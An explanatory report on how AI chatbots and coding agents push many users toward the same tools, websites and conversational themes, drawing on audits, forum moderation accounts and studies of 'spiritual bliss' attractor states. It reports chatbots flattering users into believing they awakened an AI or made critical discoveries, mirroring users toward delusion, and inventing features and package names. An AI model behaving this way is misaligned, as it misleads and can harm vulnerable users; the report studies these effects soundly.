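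Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether models choose a tool because it is good or because it appears often in training data. Popularity alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a tool the first choice. Redux, a well-established JavaScript library for keeping track of a program's state, was never the first choice in 88 answers, though the models mentioned it 23 times. Express, a popular web framework, was never a first choice either.

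GitHub Actions has the most lopsided result in the audit, but it may be one of the tools that gains least, because many developers would have picked it without an assistant's help. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (Hora, 2026) examined 10,000 projects and found that GitHub Actions had become the dominant service of its kind over the past decade, a rise that began well before coding agents. Redux's share, by contrast, should fall if enough people start projects with Claude Code.

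Amplifying profits if companies that make developer tools believe that agents decide which tools succeed. It sells these companies private benchmarks, and offers to turn the findings into changes to their documentation and marketing that will make models more likely to pick their tools. Its counts are still useful because it publishes its definitions and examples of its prompts. But the audit can't establish that Claude Code is a "new gatekeeper", as Amplifying describes it, because the four projects had no real users.

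### When the winner changes

The starting project strongly affects which tools Claude Code picks. In the February audit, when asked how to put an application online, it chose the hosting service Vercel for both JavaScript web applications every time it made an identifiable pick. For the Python service, it picked Railway 82% of the time. Some differences between projects are trivial, such as recommending the framework FastAPI for a project that already used it. The wording of the question mattered less than the project. On average, 76% of the phrasings in a category led to the same top tool.

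A coding assistant's default choice can change completely with a new model release. Prisma and Drizzle are rival libraries that connect a JavaScript program to its database. Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma in 79% of its answers and Drizzle in 21%. Opus 4.5 chose Drizzle in 60%, and Opus 4.6 chose it every time. In Python, Celery, an established tool for running jobs in the background, fell from 100% of answers with Sonnet 4.5 to zero with Opus 4.6. Each of these figures is based on at most 15 answers about a single project, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a change from 100% to zero is hard to attribute to chance. Researchers could also use such a change as a natural experiment to study how a model's choices affect what developers adopt.

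Amplifying repeated the test with Claude Fable 5 and published the results in July 2026, in *What Fable Actually Chooses*. The model chose GitHub Actions and Stripe in every identifiable pick in their categories. The top pick changed in six of the 19 categories that the company compared. In caching, for example, Redis led with 42% in February, while the agent's own code led with 57% in July. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the February figures pool three models and the July figures come from one. For instance, Drizzle counts as a new winner in July, though Opus 4.6 had already switched to it.

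Code that the agent wrote itself made up 21.4% of Fable 5's picks, compared with 11% to 14% for the three February models and 20.5% for Opus 4.8, another recent model. Some of this code may be temporary, since all 16 caches that Fable 5 wrote came with a note naming Redis as the eventual replacement. For one login system, the agent explained that it had avoided the service Supabase because only the user could create the required account and keys, a step that would hardly deter a human developer.

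Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 picked the same tool for 80% of the requests that Amplifying could compare. They could also disagree consistently. When the browser application needed interface components, Fable 5 installed Mantine in all ten identifiable picks, while Opus 4.8 recommended shadcn/ui. Fable 5's choices still depended on the project, as the earlier models' choices had, and its top pick varied by project in 13 of the 20 categories.

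### Agents from different companies

Developers who use different companies' agents get different defaults more often. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), Amplifying put the same questions to Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.3). The test used five projects and 12 categories, nearly all of them new, and produced 1,452 picks.

The two agents had the same top pick in seven categories, but in six of those the pick was to write the code themselves. The only product that both agents put first was Grafana, which collects and displays a program's logs.

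The agents differed most in their choice of software for running JavaScript outside a browser. Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, in 63% of its answers. Codex chose it in 13% and preferred the older Node.js. Statsig, a feature-flag service that OpenAI had bought, was the first choice in 27% of Codex's answers and in none of Claude Code's, though Claude Code mentioned it in 28%. The pattern is consistent with favouritism, but Amplifying calls the gaps correlational and notes that differences in training data or documentation could also produce them. Testing models from before the purchases would be more informative. The Bun comparison also had only 30 answers per agent.

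Developers' choices are less concentrated when agents favor different tools. In the JavaScript category, the effective number of options was about 2.3 for Claude Code and 3.2 for Codex. If half of all developers followed each agent, the number for the whole group would be about 3.7, higher than for either agent alone. This benefit disappears if nearly everyone uses the same agent.

Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.2% of the package references from 2024-generation commercial models named packages that did not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five newer models and found 104 invented names that all five had produced. Developers with no connection to one another can therefore get the same wrong name, and an attacker who publishes harmful code under that name could reach all of them.

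### Projects that already exist

Amplifying's projects were nearly empty, which leaves an agent unusually free to choose. Most professional work happens in code that already has its tools. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked at 26,760 real changes that five coding agents had proposed to 1,832 well-known public projects. (A pull request is a proposed change that the people who run the project can accept or reject.)

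Only 345 of the proposals, or 1.3%, added a new dependency. In almost all the others, the agent worked with the existing dependencies, so people's earlier choices stayed in place. Maintainers accepted 57% of the proposals that added a dependency, compared with 73% of all proposals. They may have rejected some for reasons unrelated to the new package, but in projects like these a person usually still decides whether to accept a proposal.

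The agents also used many different libraries. They used 3,988 outside packages in all, and their 2,128 new dependencies included 1,119 different packages. Twist and Zhang contrast this with the narrow preferences in the earlier library study. But a game, a bank's website and a weather model need different libraries anyway, which weakens the contrast. Testing whether agents favour the same tool requires comparing projects with the same need, as Amplifying did. Much of the variety among new dependencies also came from a few proposals that set up whole new projects.

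An agent's defaults therefore probably matter most when a project starts. They could still have a lasting effect, because later agents, like later employees, tend to keep the tools already in use.

### Effects on real code

No study so far appears to have isolated the causal effect of coding assistants' choices on which packages people adopt. The existing evidence is correlational, and some of it is more persuasive than the rest. Researchers could use the design of either of two related studies to investigate the causal effect. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to estimate how losing access changed developers' activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) reports a field experiment that manipulated signs of popularity for Python packages and found no clear effect on downloads.

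Coding assistants are used widely enough for an effect to be possible. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, searched GitHub for public commits, or saved changes, that credit an AI tool. They found 16.46 million in September 2026, about twenty times as many as a year earlier, and 87% of them credited Claude Code. Many people leave no such credit, so 87% isn't Claude Code's market share, but the figures suggest that one agent's defaults reach a lot of new code.

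*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) comes closest to measuring an effect. It analyses 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so differences in the task can't explain differences between their programs.

Burtch first looks at a choice that matters little. Programs that use random numbers often set a seed, a starting number that lets other people reproduce the result. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT came out, the share of seeded programs that used 42 was rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Afterwards, the monthly increase was about 0.9 points larger, and the share reached 91.9% in May 2026. On the old trend, it would have been about 56%.

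The contestants also chose more similar libraries. Burtch scored how much the library names differed between programs, where 0 means identical and a score near 1 means almost nothing in common. The average was about 0.85 in 2019 and stayed flat until ChatGPT's release. Then it fell by about 0.003 a month, or roughly 0.13 over three and a half years. The contestants' choices of machine-learning algorithms did not converge in this way, and neither did their approaches to the problem on a broader measure.

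Burtch's explanation is that people tell the assistant which algorithm they want and leave the routine parts to it. The model then uses its defaults for whatever they don't specify. This explanation fits the audits well, and if it is right, convergence would spread as people delegate more. Programmers doing routine work might leave more to the assistant than contestants do, because contestants have a strong reason to try something different from their rivals.

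The timing doesn't prove that assistants were responsible, since tutorials and the libraries themselves changed over the same years. An influx of beginners is a less likely explanation, because programs by people who had competed before ChatGPT also became more alike in their wording. Burtch also trained software to recognise comments written by a model. Among programs by the same person, and after adjusting for differences between contests, those with the most model-like comments were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 as the seed than those with the least model-like comments. This is good evidence about the seed, but only indirect support for the finding about libraries.

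In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result. They estimated how much of the Python code on GitHub was written by AI, and compared each American developer's work at different times up to 2024. When AI wrote 30% of a developer's code, the developer took up 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. They caution that their design is not optimised for causal claims. For example, a developer who moves into an unfamiliar field may need both new libraries and more help from AI.

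The two findings are compatible, because assistants may be introducing many programmers to the same new libraries. But the studies cover different people and years, and neither tracked both range and distinctiveness in the same group.

Developers are publishing more new packages, but this doesn't show that they are using a wider variety of them. Malo and colleagues found that the number of new packages on PyPI grew by an average of 26% a year before ChatGPT's release, 1% a year from then until early 2025, and 23% a year after the first coding agents arrived. Over the same periods, growth on crates.io, the registry for Rust, went from 39% to 19% and then to 123%. The researchers do not claim that agents caused the increase, and the date that best fits the change differs between registries.

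*ADK Arena* (2026) counted downloads of 51 frameworks for building AI agents, and the top five accounted for over 93%. This shows concentration at one moment but doesn't link it to a model's advice. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people chose a framework, because they include packages installed automatically when another package needs them.

If agents write more code themselves, companies might buy less software. In a 2026 survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one purchase because it could build the function with coding agents. This shift doesn't appear in national figures yet. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the national figures value in-house software by what developers earn,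 so they wouldn't reflect an increase in how much the same staff build.

### Popular languages and new frameworks

An assistant can also favour a tool without recommending it, by writing better code with it. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, gave five models 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages, and the models succeeded more often in the mainstream languages. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) compared pairs of libraries that do similar jobs and found that the quality of model-written code differed significantly between the two libraries in 11.17% of pairs. A developer might sensibly choose the library that the assistant uses best, and the resulting public code could make the next model even better at using it.

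That loop is plausible, but nobody has shown that it changes which languages people use. The mix of languages on GitHub has shifted, but Malo and colleagues note that the shift began before coding agents. Gu and colleagues leave open how much AI adds to the advantages popular languages already had.

New software is at a disadvantage because models have seen little code that uses it. *LibEvoBench* (2026) found that models did worse with recent versions of libraries whose commands keep changing, even when those versions came out before the model's training data ended. It found no such decline for libraries with stable commands. When models specify a version themselves, they tend to pick an old one. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), the typical version came out 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended.

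*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) describes a further risk that is still theoretical. In its economic model, developers who work through an agent no longer read a package's documentation or report its bugs. The package's volunteer maintainers lose the attention that rewarded them, and fewer people share new packages.

Yet Drizzle, which dates from 2022, displaced the older Prisma in Claude Code's answers within a few releases. A new library can still become a model's choice, at least once enough people have used it and written about it. The first year or two are probably harder, when a framework needs users to produce the examples that future models will learn from, but agents are least likely to choose it.

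## Visitors sent to the same website or forum

Website visits prompted by a chatbot are usually harder to count than a coding assistant's library choices, which are recorded in files where anyone can count them. The site's owner usually sees one more visitor, with no record of the chatbot's advice. In 2025, though, the people running a sheet-music service and a discussion forum both noticed visitors that they traced to chatbots.

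### A feature that did not exist

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can play back and edit. Its founder, Holovaty, reads the error logs to see which images the scanner handled badly. His *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025) describes how he found screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the logs. The screenshots showed ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written in plain text, with a row of hyphens for each string and numbers for the frets. Soundslice couldn't read this notation and had never advertised that it could, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*.

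Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and got the same advice to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it played. PC Gamer's *'Gaslight-driven development'* quotes his estimate of 5 to 10 such images a day for a month or two. He considered ignoring them or putting up a banner saying the feature didn't exist. Soundslice eventually built a tablature importer and changed the text on its scanning page to mention it. Holovaty was happy to add a useful tool but wondered whether a company should be "developing features in response to misinformation".

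The uploads are unusually clear evidence that people followed ChatGPT's advice, because the advice was wrong. The service had never supported tablature, so hardly anyone would have uploaded it without being told to, and the screenshots show that the advice came from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had told the same people to upload ordinary sheet music, their files would have looked like everyone else's, and nobody could have known which of them would have used the service anyway.

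Five to ten images a day for 30 to 60 days comes to only 150 to 600 images, and fewer people than that if some tried more than once. Slashdot's *Soundslice Adds ASCII Tab Support After ChatGPT Hallucinates Feature* quotes a report that the volume was too low to strain the company's storage or bandwidth.

The logs also leave out everyone who read the advice and did nothing, and anyone who reached the home page and gave up. They show that some people follow a chatbot's advice, but not what share do. No one counted how often ChatGPT named Soundslice rather than a rival.

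Once the importer worked, this source of evidence was lost, because tablature no longer caused an error and a user might have learned about the feature from Soundslice itself. ChatGPT's false statement had also become true, so its mistake changed what the site offered as well as who visited it.

### New users at LessWrong

LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI, and its moderators review new users' posts before they appear. In July 2025 one moderator, Raemon, wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent" AI they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Most of the posts also looked AI-written. Raemon wished someone would write a standard reply to these people, and *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* was an attempt to provide one.

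His figure was an impression from the moderation queue. In a table his colleague RobertM had compiled, the average was closer to 8 a day in the previous month, up from less than 1 in earlier periods. Raemon found this confusing, because the moderators were handling around 30 new users each morning and he felt that they rejected more than half, probably more than three-quarters, as AI-written. He suggested that he might be lumping different groups together, and that submissions sometimes piled up when the moderators put off the job.

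The table left out that month's 80 comments. Including them adds two or three a day and brings the total to just under 11, at the bottom of Raemon's range.

Even the lower count is at least an eightfold rise, and very few people produced it. Eight a day is 56 a week, or one for every 12.5 million of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly that summer. Advice that almost nobody receives or follows can still fill a small forum's queue if everyone who follows it goes to the same place.

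### Where chatbots suggested posting

A user named Stephen replied to Raemon with a possible explanation. He suspected that chatbots were very likely to recommend LessWrong as a place to publish this kind of material. He spent 20 minutes checking and reported six conversations, all of which included LessWrong among the chatbot's suggestions. Four were on free services with no history: two with Grok, one with ChatGPT and one with a chatbot on the site DeepAI. The other two, with Claude and GPT-4o, were on his own accounts, where he had mentioned LessWrong before.

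Six conversations are a small sample, but they provide some evidence. If chatbots named the forum only half the time, the chance of seeing it in all six would be 1 in 64. Without the two accounts that had mentioned LessWrong, the chance would be 1 in 16, which is weaker evidence but still suggests that the true rate was high for requests like his.

The check provides much less evidence about other requests. Stephen had no comparison group, such as people asking where to publish an ordinary essay about AI. If chatbots name LessWrong for those too, it may be their standard suggestion for amateur writing on AI. That would be reasonable, though someone who read the post first might advise against sending it. The chatbots also gave lists rather than a single name, and ChatGPT's included the Alignment Forum, a related site for research on AI safety, so some people may have posted to several places.

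There is also no proof that the people in the queue had received this recommendation. Asking them would have been the quickest way to find out.

If Stephen was right, the moderation counts are a poor measure of how common these experiences are. One user was alarmed that a single forum was getting 10 to 20 such posts a day, because that implied an enormous total across the internet. Another pointed out that the total can't be inferred this way if chatbots send people to LessWrong in particular.

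### A wider rise in AI-written posts

Some of the increase would probably have happened without any recommendation, because chatbots make long posts easy to produce. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, the moderator of another forum describes more and more users, mostly new ones, opening topics "more like a thesis than communication". Moderating had become too much work for a small team, so the moderator set up an AI agent to scan new members' topics and flag any that looked machine-written.

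Academic sites have had similar trouble. In November 2025, SocArXiv, where social scientists share papers before peer review, stopped taking most new submissions about AI for about three months. Its director said the pause was meant partly to relieve the moderators (Cohen, 2026).

The closest comparison to LessWrong is the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. A daily reader there complained of 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them long, AI-written and from brand-new accounts. Another user wondered whether chatbots were sending people there too. The first reader suspected instead that automated programs were signing up and posting with no person involved. If so, the posts would not reflect people's choices to visit the forum.

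LessWrong is unusual because so many strangers arrived with nearly the same story, and chatbots readily named the forum. Chatbot recommendations likely led some of them there. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody has compared the rise at LessWrong with the rise at similar forums that chatbots seldom mention.

### What arrived in 2026

About eight months after his first report, Raemon wrote that posts about awakened AI had become much less common. He recalled the earlier figure as 15 to 20 a day, though he had originally written 10 to 20. People were instead posting write-ups of machine-learning experiments they had supposedly worked on with a chatbot for months. They often admitted having no background in the field but said they had made a good-faith effort to check the work.

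These posts took longer to judge. They sounded plausible at a glance and used the right technical terms, but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of them was genuine.

Raemon's account doesn't establish why the first kind of post declined. Both the chatbots and people's familiarity with them had changed by then. Repeating Stephen's six conversations would at least have shown whether chatbots still named the forum.

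Later in 2026, Raemon described another type of newcomer. Twice in one week, new users wrote that Claude had told them it was important for it to talk to its creators, and asked for help posting about this on LessWrong. Raemon linked these cases to Claude Opus 4.7, which some of the users had named. These reports are more direct than anything from 2025, because the users themselves said a chatbot had prompted them to come. But there were only a few, and Raemon still thought the most likely explanation was role-play that the users had taken seriously. He would have been more impressed if a model had raised the matter unprompted while doing something unrelated, such as building an app.

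Someone proposed setting up a separate website for such messages and sending these users there. Raemon doubted this would be good for them, because they would probably reinforce one another's misunderstandings.

OpenAI itself has received at least one such visitor. In *A Story of a Gullible User Who Tried to Contact OpenAI Staff*, a self-described amateur recalls asking ChatGPT increasingly strange questions until it said they had made a critical discovery and should report it to the company, which they did.

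### The forums' rules

In spring 2025, before Raemon's report, LessWrong adopted a policy that barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. Established users could get help from a model if they verified everything, spent at least a minute on every 50 words, and avoided typical AI-assistant style. LessWrong later acknowledged that this amounted to a ban in practice, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on newcomers and very inconsistently on everyone else.

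The 2026 policy allows AI-written text if the author puts it in a marked block that names the model. Text that a model wrote and a person edited counts as AI output, and so does a person's draft that a model heavily edited. Light editing and research help are fine. Software scores every new post and rejects those with too much unmarked AI text. The filter now also applies to established users, and the moderators lowered the threshold for rejection.

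The forum's main reason is that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers want to know what the author believes and may ask why the author is so confident of a claim, but someone who pasted in a model's sentence may have no answer. One moderator put more weight on the idea that by posting something, an author implicitly vouches that every statement in it is worth reading.

Some established users objected. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, dictates rough drafts and has a model turn them into prose that he then edits. He feared he would have to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written. The moderators replied that the posts he linked were fine and that none would have triggered the filter.

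The rules also make an exception for AI agents, which may post without a human partner if they have information that isn't widely known and good reason to think that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. LessWrong wrote that clause in 2025, well before new users began arriving with messages they attributed to Claude.

The EA Forum (2026) is more lenient. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some people disclosed uses that didn't need disclosing, while others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming they had edited it substantially. Since July 2026 it has used Pangram, a commercial detector, to sort posts into four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written. Readers can decide what to skip, and authors can dispute a label.

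These rules affect what the forums publish but don't stop a chatbot from recommending the forums. They also make the moderation counts harder to use as evidence. If a forum lowers its threshold for rejection, rejections go up even when the same number of people arrive, so counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

### Reporters who asked how people found them

Koebler (2026), in *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations*, reported that 404 Media, a technology news outlet, had received dozens of obviously AI-written tips over several months, many of them about ordinary customer-service problems. In October the staff began asking senders how they had found the outlet, and everyone who replied named an AI chatbot.

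Some senders shared their ChatGPT conversations. A man in Russia had asked how to recover a banned Instagram account holding 13 years of photos. ChatGPT suggested contacting journalists, listed outlets including 404 Media, with Koebler's address, and wrote the email in English. An Italian painter with a similar problem said ChatGPT had suggested Koebler when he was looking for reporters who cover Meta.

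Koebler can link a chatbot's advice to what people did because the staff asked the senders, whereas LessWrong's counts don't show that link. But the staff wrote back only to people whose emails already looked AI-written, so they could easily have missed someone who found the outlet through a chatbot but wrote their own email. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) adds that 404 Media examined only a small number of conversations and didn't estimate how often ChatGPT makes such referrals.

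The emails also show that a chatbot's list can have more effect when people are choosing whom to contact than when they are shopping, because they can email everyone on the list with no extra effort, especially if the chatbot writes the email. One complaint about Verizon phone service went to four people at 404 Media as well as seven other news organisations.

According to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*, the chatbot also repeatedly told people in distress or caught up in conspiracy theories to email Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times*. It described her as "empathetic" and "grounded", and said she had researched AI. Hill was a reasonable person to suggest because she had reported on people whose conversations with chatbots went badly wrong, but one reporter can't respond to everyone who is sent to her.

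### Charities and career advisers

Few published figures show how often chatbots refer donors to charities, and much of the discussion is about what might happen. Charities seem a good source for such figures, since many ask new donors how they heard of them.

In *The New Nonprofit Visibility Gap*, Dunckelman and Pfeifer argue that AI is narrowing the ways donors find charities. They imagine a new donor who wants to save children's lives and who, a few years ago, might have spent an hour looking through charity ratings and annual reports. This is a plausible account of how giving could become more concentrated, but a hypothetical example isn't evidence that it has.

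Uchida (2025), in *How will AI tools affect online giving?*, summarises a report by the agency Blue State that drew on traffic to 24 nonprofit websites and a survey of donors. The report found that donors were increasingly using AI to look for charities and warned that this could reduce online giving. A fall in visits to charity websites would not necessarily mean that donors were choosing fewer charities, because some may read about a charity in a chatbot's answer and skip its website.

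Chatbots' recommendations are easier to test. Readers of *Answer engine optimisation*, a test posted on the EA Forum, noted that chatbots cited credible, evidence-based sources when asked broad questions about the best charities, but did so less on narrower subjects, such as animals or Africa. One reader saw an opportunity for charities to publish pages worded like the questions people ask, which would be a way to compete for chatbots' recommendations.

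GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a small number of them, might gain from those broad questions. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $616 million raised, 49% more than in 2024. Most of the growth came from returning donors, who gave 77% more than the year before, so people who discovered GiveWell through a chatbot in 2025 can't account for most of it. They could still make up a large share of its new donors, who often start with small gifts.

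Surveys that ask people how they found an organisation can miss the role chatbots played. Since 2014, a regular survey of people in effective altruism has asked where they first heard of the movement, counting whatever each respondent considers the main source. One common answer is 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Someone whom ChatGPT sent to 80,000 Hours might well name 80,000 Hours without mentioning ChatGPT. A second question about how respondents found that source would identify such cases.

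80,000 Hours now also runs its own AI adviser, built on Claude, which can search the organisation's whole job board and remember what a user has said about their skills. If it uses both well, it could send people to a wider range of jobs than a general chatbot would, including obscure ones. The organisation could also compare the adviser's suggestions with what people go on to view, because it runs both the adviser and the job board.

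Other organisations may soon get some of this information from OpenAI. Nonprofit Tech for Good's *How to Claim Your Nonprofit's Business Profile on ChatGPT* (2026) explains that businesses and charities can now verify an official profile in ChatGPT, which gives them access to a feature called Insights. If Insights reports both how often ChatGPT names an organisation and how many people then visit its site, a charity could calculate what share of people act on the recommendation. Soundslice could not calculate this from its error logs.

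## Long conversations that end on the same themes

Many of the newcomers whose posts overloaded LessWrong's moderators in 2025 wrote nearly the same story, that their chatbot had woken up after days or weeks of conversation. It often called itself Nova and talked about spirals, recursion and resonance. These people seemed to have no connection with one another, yet many went on to do similar things, such as starting forums or campaigning for AI rights.

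None of these users had asked for a recommendation in the ordinary sense. But if a model leads people who have no contact with each other to the same themes, their choices can still converge. If users instead picked up the themes from one another, the chatbot only helped a fad spread.

### A survey of public posts

The fullest record is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She looked through hundreds of accounts by hand, possibly thousands, most of them on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She found many more that she didn't get around to recording, and she had searched only about half of one list of relevant Reddit communities.

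In one reply to readers, she estimated the total at 2,000 to 10,000 cases, and in another at about 2,000 to tens of thousands. She said she was not at all confident in the figure. She assumed roughly 800 million ChatGPT users, so 2,000 to 10,000 cases would be between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000 users. One reader pointed out that most people post little or nothing online, so the true number could exceed a million if the same is true of these users. It would be much lower if the chatbot persuades most of them to post.

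In a typical case, someone reported in April 2025 that their AI had awakened, and in May introduced it on Reddit with a long statement that the AI had written. A project usually followed, such as a forum, a manifesto or a set of prompts meant to awaken other people's chatbots. By July, some accounts were posting almost nothing but AI-written text. Lopez found hardly any such cases before January, a few in early spring, a sudden rise at the start of April and a decline in August.

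She was looking for accounts that fitted this pattern, so she counted only cases that shared the themes. Someone whose long conversations always ended on medieval farming would not be in her sample. The 115 cases are good evidence that the pattern existed, but we can't use them to estimate what share of long conversations end this way.

### Two copies of Claude

Models can reach similar themes with no person in the conversation. For the 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model, Anthropic connected two copies of it and gave them minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness or their own existence. They then moved to effusive gratitude, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached cosmic unity or similar spiritual themes. Some ended in emoji or near-silence.

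Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that conversations tend to reach and stay in, even when they start differently. The company said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

Across 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared at least once in each and about 96 times on average. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of them. Its average of 15 uses per conversation is misleading, because one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses. Claude's conversations therefore resemble the Reddit posts more closely in their general subject than in their use of spirals.

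A small tendency can have a large effect in a long conversation. Before each reply, the model reads everything written so far, so a subject that has come up once is more likely to come up again. Suppose each turn has a 3% chance of moving the conversation to a certain theme, where it then stays. About 14% of conversations will have reached the theme after 5 turns, 60% after 30 turns, and 95% after 100 turns. People who ask a chatbot one quick question might never notice a tendency that shows up in nearly every very long chat.

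In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, both said they were surprised by how little prompting the behaviour needed. Bowman favoured an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which training makes the model slightly inclined to be warm and curious, and two copies keep amplifying this in each other. Fish found it odd that this one tendency overwhelmed all the others. Simple amplification also doesn't explain why the conversations moved from excitement to calm, since it might be expected to make them more and more excited.

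When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual part. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, the state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. This suggests that a task reduces the drift but does not always prevent it.

### Models from other companies

Later studies found the same state in some other models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models each talk to a copy of itself five times, for 60 messages each time. Four models from different companies settled into spiritual or symbolic language within the first half of the conversation: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

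The drift is therefore common but far from universal, even among models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the conversations, so its classifications affected which ones counted, including its own. A more serious gap is that the only OpenAI model tested was GPT-4.1 nano, whereas Lopez traced the vast majority of her cases to GPT-4o. The experiment shows that several companies' models can drift this way, but not whether GPT-4o does.

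When conversations start with a topic, different models end up discussing it in different ways. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial subjects. They represented each reply as an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mostly the model's manner of discussing it. Each model's debates ended in a separate region of the embedding space, and the same happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones.

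Ko and Geiping also had different models talk to each other. Claude Haiku's partners moved toward its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The themes a conversation ends on can therefore depend on both participants, which matters when one of them is a person.

### What models write about when nobody chooses the subject

A tendency toward mysticism shared by all models should also appear when a single model writes freely. Results from such tests depend heavily on the instructions. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) tested models with short inputs that gave no topic and found that the most common subjects differed between model families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced programming content in 27.1% of its outputs and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%.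 DeepSeek often wrote about religion, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions.

Models give more uniform results when they are told to choose freely. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models each wrote 20 essays on any topic they liked, and another model labelled 336 of the 400 (84%) "contemplative". The next most common label was "whimsical", with 19 essays. These labels describe style more than subject, since an essay about tides can be as contemplative as one about consciousness. When the same models had tools to use, they chose different tasks.

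Small changes in the wording of an invitation can also change which topic a model picks. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared three ways of inviting a model to choose a topic. When told to talk about anything it wanted, Claude Opus 4 often wrote about nature, especially ocean life, though abstract themes were more frequent. "Bioluminescence" was its sixth most common topic. So even Claude Opus 4, the model with the best-documented drift toward spiritual themes, does not always begin with consciousness when it is free to choose.

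Asking models about themselves makes their answers more alike. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), researchers prompted models to keep attending to their own processing, without having them talk to a second copy. The models then described subjective experience, and these descriptions were significantly more similar across model families than those of the comparison states. A user who keeps asking a chatbot what it is like to be a chatbot is doing something similar, and could get much the same answer as someone asking another company's model.

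### Hints from the user

Justis Mills, who wrote the reply to newcomers that Raemon had wanted, gave more weight to the user's influence on the conversation. He argues that learning to predict text makes a model very good at inferring things about a writer from small cues, and that post-training then rewards it for replies people like. By his account, the model can therefore detect when a particular person would enjoy a spiritual conversation with a newly conscious machine, and it provides one.

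Mills cited a Reddit user who had a psychotic episode after about a week of such conversations. The user had assumed, as a kind of experiment, that the chatbot was conscious. They recognised only afterwards that they had been asking leading questions and getting leading answers.

This would explain why most people never meet a spiral-loving persona, since most give no sign of wanting one. It also fits Lopez's observation that the few personas opposed to spirals seemed to share their users' views. In an informal test, one of her readers pasted text from an online generator of new-age nonsense into Qwen3 and o3, and both replied with more mysticism. When the reader instead used text from two mystical books, scrambled almost word by word, none of the models responded that way, so mystical vocabulary alone may not be enough to prompt such replies.

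Tests with simulated users are more systematic, and they show that a model's behavior depends on the kind of person it is talking to. In Spiral-Bench, the tested model talks to another model playing a curious, overeager user who eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs. One of Lopez's readers quoted a researcher, Tim Hua, as saying that Claude Sonnet 4 did badly on it. The same model did well in Hua's own tests, where the simulated users were under stress, for example after a divorce.

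Mirroring explains the details less well. A user who hints at wanting an awakened AI has not hinted at spirals or the name Nova. One reader of Mills's piece made this objection, recalling that Claude 3 Opus had already used the name in March 2024. "Nova" may be the most common answer, as "oak" is when the request is for a tree. If a model favours one name for an awakened AI, people who separately ask their chatbots to name themselves will get the same one.

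Mirroring and drift can also combine. In Anthropic's experiment, each copy of Claude mirrored the other's warmth. A user who responds enthusiastically to every mystical reply could take the place of the second copy. The model would provide the themes, and the user's reactions would determine how far the conversation goes.

### Prompts and posts passed between users

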